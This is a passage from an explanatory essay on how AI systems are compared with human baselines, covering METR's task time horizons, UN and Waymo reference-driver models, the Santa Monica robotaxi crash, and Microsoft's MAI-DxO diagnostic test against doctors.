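Kwa and colleagues dropped the failed attempts because many seemed to have little to do with difficulty. Contractors lacked the relevant expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The payment scheme also made it worthwhile for them to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task likely to earn them more. But the researchers acknowledge that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and the models look worse. The problem is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

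Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners. It came out at around 1.5 hours, though one might expect about 8, since METR paid contractors for up to 8 hours per task. They think the figure is artificially low because of the incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50% for tasks of every length, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. This argument is persuasive when the question is whether a human would have failed too, because a standard that counts only successful humans can never show that a failure was shared. It would be better still to pay people properly to finish the long tasks and count every attempt.

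In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking the failures into account raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

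Another error works in the opposite direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. With so much noise, the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better. Correcting for this might reduce their 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

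### New contractors and experienced maintainers

METR also tested how much it matters whether a programmer already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real problems from one of METR's own software projects to the project's maintainers, outside contractors and three AI models. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both produced a perfect solution. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it.

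The AI models did about as well as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times. The first problem took a contractor well over an hour, so by that measure GPT-4o's average score of 0.35 out of 1 on it was unsurprising. Measured by the maintainers' times, the same score meant that the model usually failed at a 5-minute job. The models are now obsolete and the test had very few problems, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable.

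METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as something a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours. An experienced employee could do it faster.

This advice is easy to forget when the numbers get large. Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the ratio from METR's small test applied, a 40-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours. It may well not apply, because the gap probably narrows as contractors get to know the code on longer tasks. METR would have to time maintainers on long tasks to find out.

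People have done few of the long tasks under timed conditions. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Of these, 31 were at least 8 hours long, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for 29% of all tasks. METR's March analysis found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could take 2 hours or 32.

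Nguyen and Fithian also found that how long a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that require judgement. In one judgement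 task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### The person whom the system would replace

An employer deciding whether to use an AI system wants to know how it compares with the employee who does the work now. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) came close to testing this by giving six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

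This doesn't contradict the finding that models can do a contractor's week of programming, because the tasks and the human used for comparison were both different. Epoch's employees know their organisation, its data and what their colleagues will accept, whereas METR chose tasks that a stranger could do from the instructions. METR's results are therefore more relevant to a company that hires freelancers for self-contained programming jobs, and Hong's to one that wants to replace an experienced researcher.

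The person being replaced also has tools. METR excluded attempts in which contractors used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI on the 8-hour machine-learning tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to other tasks and compares models with a median AI researcher working without AI help. A language model estimated how long such researchers would need, and nobody timed them. The article notes that people with AI help would finish faster, which would shorten the time horizon of a model with the same abilities.

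An unaided human is the right comparison for finding out what a model can do that people can't do alone. But if a company's programmers already use an AI assistant, an autonomous agent would replace both the programmers and the assistant. The agent could beat an unaided programmer and still be worse than what the company has now.

Colleagues, such as the second person whose approval AWS normally required in the Kiro case, matter for the same reason. A physician can consult a specialist or order another test, and a study that forbids this measures the physician alone rather than the care the hospital provides.

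Sometimes the system would replace nobody. If a rural clinic sends its scans away and waits three weeks for a report, software that reads them the same day may help patients even if it is somewhat less accurate than the radiologist. The clinic would have to compare the harm from extra errors with the harm from the delay, so knowing how accurate the average or best radiologist is would not be enough.

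### Describing the human in enough detail

Readers can make these distinctions only if researchers report who the human participants were. Wei and colleagues used research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and used it to review the 115 studies. They criticize, among other things, claims of "super-human" performance. Such a claim needs a measured difference between the model and a known group of people, which a score from a few unspecified volunteers can't provide.

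*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what evaluators should disclose about a human baseline in a model report:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- the participants' results, with a justification if the summary measure differs from the one used for the model
- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources that participants could use

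An evaluator without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

METR's work shows why such details are worth including. If Kwa and colleagues had reported only that experts took 2 hours, readers couldn't have known three facts that each change what that figure means: the experts were new to the code, METR had dropped the failed attempts, and contractors could earn more by giving up.

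The checklist items don't prevent an evaluator from choosing a convenient human after seeing the results. The maker of the car with 3 crashes per million miles would prefer a comparison with the mean driver, at 4, to one with the median driver, at 2. An evaluator can avoid suspicion of this by naming the human before the test and explaining the choice. If the system is meant to replace a particular group of workers, the evaluator should test people from that group. If nobody yet knows whom the system will replace, as with a new robotaxi service, it is better to publish comparisons with both the average and the attentive driver.

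## Simulating the driver who was not there

No real driver is always attentive, so there are no crash records for one. A company that wants to compare its automated car with an always-attentive driver has to simulate that driver. Engineers take a recording or reconstruction of what the car faced, remove the car's reaction, and let a reference driver model control the car from the moment the danger appears. The output depends on several choices the engineers make, even when it looks precise, as Waymo's 14 mph does.

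### From the hazard to the injury

A simulation of this kind has five steps:

1. The analyst decides when the hazard begins, such as when a child comes into view or when a car in the next lane starts to drift. This starts the clock.
2. The car continues at its original speed for the length of the modelled driver's response time.
3. The modelled driver brakes, or in some models swerves, as hard as the model allows.
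4. The simulation calculates whether the car still hits anything, and at what speed.
5. A separate formula converts the impact speed into a probability of serious injury.

For a car that brakes in a straight line towards something that stays in its path, the calculation is short. Let v be the car's speed, t the driver's response time, a the braking deceleration and d the distance to the hazard when it appears. The driver covers a distance of vt before braking, so:

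impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car hits at full speed before the driver has touched the brake.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, and the driver brakes at 7 m/s². A driver who responds in 1 second hits the pedestrian at about 21 mph, one who responds in 0.75 seconds hits at 14 mph, and one who responds in 0.5 seconds stops just short. An analyst who moves the start of the response time a quarter of a second earlier or later can therefore change the result as much as by replacing a quick driver with a slow one.

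### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It applies to systems that take over driving on motorways. An annex contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver for three situations: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car in front brakes. The models help to separate crashes that a human could have prevented from those a human couldn't. The automated car has to avoid the first kind but only has to reduce the severity of the second.

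One of them, which the regulation calls Performance model 1, uses fixed thresholds. The modelled driver doesn't respond to a car in the next lane until it drifts more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get to the brake, then brakes only if the time to collision (roughly, the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds. The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop, and stays there. The regulation doesn't explain where these values come from.

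This driver takes 1.15 seconds to respond, however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide. The 1.15 seconds start when that car has drifted 0.375 m, which leaves its side almost half a metre from the lane marking. If it is moving sideways at 0.4 m/s, it will just be reaching the marking when the modelled driver can start to brake, but at 1.5 m/s it will already be 1.25 m into the driver's lane.

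Performance model 2 uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this situation is dangerous" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model predicts where both cars are heading and calculates two such values. One measures how far the driver has fallen short of defensive driving, and the other how close the situation is to an unavoidable crash. While the crash value is zero, braking rises in proportion to the defensive-driving value, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a value of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². When the crash value is above zero, the driver can brake at up to 6 m/s².

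*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) proposed the fuzzy model. It objected that the regulation's original models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas a defensive driver slows down gently in advance and so avoids many emergencies. In the paper's simulations, this earlier action greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, which means a manufacturer could excuse fewer crashes.

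### Testing the UN models on real near-crashes

The fuzzy model's developers had validated it on recordings of ordinary motorway traffic, where danger is rare. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both UN models on near-crashes. It used 38 cases in which another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time to avoid a crash. The cases came from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years.

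For each case, they reconstructed the other car's path by drawing a box around it in the video from the volunteer's front camera. They then removed the volunteer's reaction by holding the volunteer's car at a constant speed from the moment the volunteer began to brake, and let each model brake when its rules required it. The other car always followed its original path.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
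|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 38 |

In the 34 cases where the threshold model braked, it did so a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human. The model crashed in three of the 38 cases. A car that never braked would have crashed in 24, so the model failed in one eighth of the cases that required a response. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which is when one would expect a driver with a fixed response time to fail.

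The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the human did, and in five cases more than 2 seconds before. In one case, it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues question whether a competent driver would brake for every small sideways movement that might lead to a collision several seconds later.

The researchers chose only near-crashes, so every human in the sample had avoided a crash. This probably didn't make the humans look much better than they were, because only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. Leaving out distracted volunteers also helped the humans, but a competent and careful driver shouldn't be distracted either. The volunteers were otherwise ordinary drivers, so a model of a careful driver ought to do at least as well.

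These errors have opposite effects on a manufacturer. If an automated car crashed in one of the three cases where the threshold model did, an examiner who relied on that model would call the crash unpreventable, even though a volunteer had prevented it. The fuzzy model could make the test stricter than any human standard. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its own lane, straightens, and two seconds later swerves across. The fuzzy model might avoid the crash only because it had braked at the first drift, which a careful human would have ignored.

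Olleja and colleagues recommend making the models respond to urgency, for example by including the other car's sideways speed. They tested only cut-ins, so their results don't show how well either model handles the regulation's other two situations.

### How Waymo models an attentive driver

The response time in Waymo's NIEON model depends on urgency. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that traditional experiments measure how quickly people respond to a prearranged signal, such as a sound or a brake light. Hazards on a real road come without a prearranged signal, and it is often unclear when to start measuring the response time. A fixed response time tends to make the modelled human too slow when danger develops quickly and too fast when it develops slowly.

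NIEON starts the clock when something surprises the driver, meaning that it violates what the driver expected. A car that brakes hard without warning is surprising almost at once, while one that slows gradually becomes surprising only over a second or two. Waymo calls the time between the start and the end of this development the ramp-up time. It fitted a straight line to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

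response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

With a made-up intercept of 0.4 seconds and a slope of 0.5, the modelled driver would respond in 0.6 seconds to a surprise that took 0.4 seconds to develop, and in 1.4 seconds to one that took 2 seconds.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready for the road. The simulation separately tests NIEON braking without swerving, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out, so keeping the best result makes NIEON harder for Waymo's car to beat.

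The intercept is a more flexible part of the standard. Raising or lowering it makes the modelled driver slower or faster in every situation, much like choosing a different percentile of attentive drivers. Waymo sets a lower intercept, and so a stricter standard, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with other vehicles. This is sensible, since a car can do more harm to pedestrians and cyclists. But it means that "an attentive human" has no single response time in Waymo's tests, because the company chooses the intercept for each type of conflict.

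Waymo then counts collisions and serious injuries for its car and for NIEON. A simulated collision counts as a serious injury event if the probability of at least a level 3 injury on a standard medical scale reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, or 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The threshold for child pedestrians is 1.5%, because the injury formula doesn't account for age and a child is more likely to be hit by the lower part of the car. To pass, Waymo's car has to do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in each group of similar scenarios, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with cyclists.

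### What the test leaves out

All of these scenarios begin when somebody else does something surprising, so they test how well the car responds to danger but not how often it creates it. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it. A driver who passes a school bus with its red lights flashing creates the danger, so a good score against NIEON does not excuse these violations.

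Waymo also concentrates on scenarios of medium difficulty. Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many scenarios where NIEON easily avoids a collision or has no chance of avoiding one, because Waymo's car would have the same outcome. That is reasonable for the impossible scenarios. For the easy ones, that reasoning depends on the car not making mistakes that no attentive person would make, and these AI-only failures are the ones an evaluator most needs to find. Kusano and colleagues rely on other methods to catch them, including hazard analysis and simulations of ordinary driving.

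The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and the researchers say they don't use them to estimate a crash rate. If Waymo's car beat NIEON in 90% of the scenarios, that wouldn't mean the car was safer in 90% of dangerous situations on the road.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison whose results Waymo first released in 2022. The researchers, who include Waymo employees, reconstructed fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON.

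| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts simulated | 16 | 16 |
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of the six collisions it did not prevent less severe and had no effect on the other. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by more than NIEON did in each of the 16 conflicts.

Comparing the software with the drivers in the original crashes would have been unfair to people, as in any test built from human failures. NIEON is a better comparison because the cases weren't selected based on how either it or the software performed. The sample is still small, and Waymo's software prevented only two more collisions than NIEON. It also reduced injury risk more than NIEON in all 16 cases, which is stronger evidence that it responds better.

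The study covers only what happens after a conflict has begun. Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated car, so whether the modelled human had slowed down before the conflict depends on whether Waymo's car had.

Starting the simulated human at the automated car's speed can favour either side. If the car approaches a junction slowly, so does the simulated human, though a real driver might have arrived much faster. The simulated human also repeats the car's mistakes, such as approaching a school too fast. Early caution made a large difference in Waymo's own results. In an earlier study, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down to let an oncoming car turn. The NIEON comparison can't measure this advantage, because it starts only once a conflict exists.

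A model that matches human responses in one kind of emergency may not match them in another. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, reviewed existing models and found that most covered only one type of scenario or one aspect of the response, such as its timing. Models trained on large driving datasets generalise better, but these datasets contain few emergencies.

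Schumann and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo, built a model in which surprise accumulates until the driver replaces the current plan. Unlike NIEON, the modelled driver has limited time to choose between braking and swerving. The driver also expects others to follow traffic rules until there is evidence that they won't. Without this assumption, the driver would treat any car in the next lane as a possible threat, much as the UN's fuzzy model sometimes does.

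The researchers adjusted their model by hand to fit human behaviour in two scenarios, a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car fails to yield at a junction. This is a better test than fitting each scenario separately. But all three scenarios involve another vehicle, so they don't show how people respond to a child who runs out between stopped cars.

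### The crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl on her way to school. According to the preliminary facts that the US National Transportation Safety Board published in March, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school. At about 8:30 a.m., it turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside and drove north at 17 mph.

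Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The robotaxi braked but still hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported only minor injuries.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, so the car was well below it. But the crash happened in a school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15 mph.

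Waymo published its account within days. It wrote that the car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, and concluded from this that the crash demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

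Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, accepts that models like NIEON are useful, but objects that they leave out the caution a careful driver would already have shown near the school. He considers a child appearing from between vehicles an ordinary event near a school in the morning. He also doubts that the word "suddenly" in Waymo's account excuses much, since a pedestrian can hardly appear from behind an SUV any other way.

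In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman said that a careful driver might have taken a different route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo in the same article to release its video so that others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Video would help settle when the hazard began. If it showed the girl getting out of the car, or her feet beneath the SUV, a careful driver might have had longer to respond than Waymo's model allowed. Outsiders would also need the model's settings, but Waymo's post doesn't give the response time or braking strength behind its figure.

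Waymo's side has a good argument too. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, who directs a research initiative on automated vehicles and cities, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. Riggs compares the robotaxi with the drivers who are actually on the road, rather than with a careful driver as Koopman does.

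NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution", including how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation covers the part of the crash that NIEON leaves out. Claims Journal mentioned it on 9 November 2026 without reporting an outcome, and the NTSB has published only preliminary facts, with no probable cause.

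### How much the approach speed matters

A rough calculation, using illustrative figures that are not Waymo's, shows how much the 14 mph depends on the modelled human's approach speed. It assumes that both the robotaxi and the human brake at a constant 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²), that the robotaxi hit the girl at exactly 6 mph, and that she stayed in the car's path.

From 17 mph, a car needs 3.22 m of braking to slow to 6 mph, but only 1.18 m to slow to 14 mph. The human must therefore have started braking 2.04 m later than the robotaxi. A car at 17 mph covers 7.6 m every second, so:

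extra delay = 2.04 / 7.6 ≈ 0.27 seconds

Waymo is in effect claiming that its car began to brake about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have. That is easy to believe, because a computer doesn't have to move a foot to a pedal.

Suppose the human takes 0.8 seconds to respond. At 17 mph, the car would travel 6.08 m in that time and another 1.18 m while braking, so the girl must have appeared about 7.26 m ahead. With this distance fixed, the formula gives the impact speed for the same attentive human at other approach speeds.

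| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 19.8 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8.7 mph |
| 14 mph | 4.3 mph |
| Below about 13.7 mph | No contact |

An attentive human who had been driving just 3 mph slower than the robotaxi would have hit the girl more gently than it did, and one driving slightly slower still would have stopped short. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed response time. If it is 0.6 seconds, the human avoids contact below about 13.2 mph, and if it is 1 second, below about 14 mph. (The distance at which the girl appears changes too, since the human has to reach her at 14 mph in each case.)

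Riggs's argument also holds up. A human driving at 20 mph, still within the limit, would barely have started to brake, and one driving at 25 mph would have hit her at full speed. Waymo and Koopman are assuming different approach speeds, so Waymo may be right that its car did better than most drivers would have, and Koopman may also be right that a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

The same calculation suggests that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at about 16 mph. It gains more than a human would from driving slower, because it responds faster and can use more of the remaining distance for braking. This may matter more to Waymo's engineers than how hard a hypothetical human would have hit her.

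A slower approach would also have given the girl more time to get across. She was coming from the robotaxi's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its path. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have passed behind her even without stopping. If so, the threshold speed for avoiding contact would be somewhat higher than 13.7 mph.

Researchers could base the approach speed on data by measuring how fast people drive along that part of 24th Street on school mornings when cars are queuing, then running the model at the whole range of speeds. If most drivers slow to 12 mph, most attentive people would have avoided the crash. If most drive at 20 mph, the robotaxi was going slower than they do, though that wouldn't make 17 mph slow enough. Until somebody does this, the claim that "an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph" should include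 the condition "if that human had also been driving at 17 mph".

### What happens after the impact

A crash can involve more than one failure, and a comparison with a human driver may excuse only one of them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then moved another 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

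A reference driver model can simulate the first contact, because somebody else's mistake put the pedestrian in the robotaxi's way. The analyst would need the distance between the robotaxi and the pedestrian, the robotaxi's speed and an attentive driver's response time. If the distance was too short for anyone to stop, the contact was a failure that a human driver would have shared. The approach also matters, since a careful driver who could already see a pedestrian in the next lane might have slowed down.

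To avoid the dragging, the robotaxi had to recognise that a person might be underneath it and stay still, which had little to do with reaction speed. A human would have needed to realise this too, but a driver who has just seen someone land in front of the car has a strong reason to stop and look. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concludes that a human driver would probably have stopped. If so, the dragging was an AI-only failure, even if the first contact was unavoidable.

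A simulation that ends with the impact speed would calculate the injuries from the first contact but leave out the 20 feet that followed. It could correctly show that a human would have done no better in that first contact. An evaluator should judge the approach, the emergency response and the behaviour after impact separately. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash also covers what the robotaxi did after it hit the girl.

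## Setting the conditions under which humans are tested

Researchers who hire a doctor or a programmer for the comparison still have to decide what that person may look up, whom they may ask, how long they have and whether they are told how they are doing. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the human score even though the AI hasn't changed.

### What hinders and helps people in a test

The table lists common test conditions, their usual effect compared with ordinary work, and a sign a reader could look for in the results.

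| Condition | Human score | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| No reference works | Lower | Errors concentrate on rare diseases or details that people normally look up. |
| No colleagues | Lower | People disagree a lot, but on many cases at least one of them is right. |
| Missing tools or records | Lower | One kind of error, such as false alarms, becomes more common. |
| Unfamiliar interface | Lower | The first few cases are slow and poor, then scores improve. |
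| Little pay or practice | Lower | Some people rush or give up, and a bonus or a trial run raises scores. |
| Knowing it is a test | Usually higher | People find more than their work records show, often with more false alarms. |
| No fatigue or interruptions | Higher | Scores beat those from the end of a real shift. |
| Cases tidied by other people | Higher | Scores fall when people get the raw notes. |
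| Immediate feedback | Higher | Scores climb during the test and drop when the feedback stops. |

A missing tool may affect only one kind of error. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that seeing a woman's earlier mammograms helps radiologists avoid false alarms but doesn't help them find more cancers. A test that withheld the earlier images would therefore make radiologists look overcautious.

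Fatigue is harder to recognise. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a review in which radiologists spent 9% to 23% less time per case as a session went on. In the three studies with the longest sessions, they also became less likely to report disease. Fatigue could explain both changes, but the reviewers warned that the radiologists might have been adapting to an unusual set of cases.

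Sometimes the people in a comparison had little reason to try hard. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a study that compared doctors' replies to 195 questions on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's replies to the same questions. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Doctors may write far less to a stranger on Reddit than to a patient.

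### Microsoft's test of 21 doctors

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system MAI-DxO had solved 85.5% of a set of very difficult medical cases, while experienced doctors had solved 20%. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) drew its 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which had chosen them because they were hard and instructive rather than typical.

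A doctor or an AI system begins each case with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

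A second model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, which roughly means the patient would get the right treatment. Physicians who graded a sample mostly agreed with the Judge, and when they disagreed, they usually found it too strict.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. The version that scored 85.5% runs several panels and combines their answers.

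The 21 human participants practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests, and didn't learn whether their diagnoses were right. They completed an average of 36 difficult cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total.

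| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores cover all 304 cases, whereas the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. The gap remains on those 56, of which a single-panel version of MAI-DxO solved 83.9%. Most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

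The interface also differed slightly, in that the AI systems could send several requests at once but the doctors had to send them one at a time. When Nori and colleagues made MAI-DxO send its requests one at a time, its accuracy didn't change, so batching hadn't given it an unfair advantage. The doctors may still have needed a few cases to get used to the program.

### The ban on search, textbooks and colleagues

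Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The published cases are online, so searching for an unusual combination of symptoms might have led to the answer. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors rather than AI tools. King and Nori (2025) add in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks, "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

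Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy reply in *AI vs doctors* that Microsoft took away "the core resources that define contemporary medical practice". They also object that the cases were atypical and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about doctors.

Their objection to the ban is the strongest of these. The risk of finding the published answer is a good reason to forbid web searches, but a textbook printed before the case was published can't contain the answer, and a colleague who hasn't read the journal can't know it. Microsoft could have allowed both, and if it had used unpublished cases, it could have allowed searches too.

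The small number of doctors matters less. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best doctor solved only 41% of their cases, a smaller share than GPT-4o working alone. A larger group would give a more precise average, but bad luck in recruiting generalists is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

The ban's effect on the doctors' scores is harder to estimate. To match MAI-DxO's 83.9%, they would have had to solve another 64% of the cases, or four fifths of those they got wrong. Textbooks might help a doctor who has found the right clues but doesn't know the disease. They would help less if the doctor never ordered the decisive test.

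Consulting colleagues might help doctors more. Nori et al. plotted each doctor's score on each case, so an analyst could count how often at least one doctor was right. With nearly 14 diagnoses per case, at least one would often be right even if each doctor were usually wrong, and a real team would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The count would therefore be an upper limit on what these doctors could have achieved by pooling their answers.

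The doctors also had some advantages they would lack in ordinary practice. Nobody interrupted them, and the Gatekeeper answered in clinical language. In one published transcript, MAI-DxO asks a patient to describe her problems in her own words, and the answer includes "orthopnea requiring three pillows". A real patient would say that she can't breathe lying down, or might not mention it. The clinical wording raises the AI's score too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

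Microsoft's result supports the claim that MAI-DxO solves difficult published cases far better than a generalist working alone from memory. It doesn't show that a hospital would make fewer mistakes with MAI-DxO than without it, because the hospital's generalists would refer many such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team. A team seems the more natural comparison for a system that imitates a panel of doctors. Still, o3 scored 78.6% without any panel, so most of the advantage comes from the underlying model.

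### Radiologists in the laboratory and in the clinic

People can perform differently in a test than at work, even with all their usual tools. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic, where they had also differed less from one another. If that is generally true, laboratory studies underestimate radiologists' performance and make AI systems look better by comparison.

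Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms under false names into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but adding them raised the share of cancers the radiologists saw only from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported noticing an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

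The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. People who rarely see a target seem to become less willing to report one and quicker to stop looking, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect.

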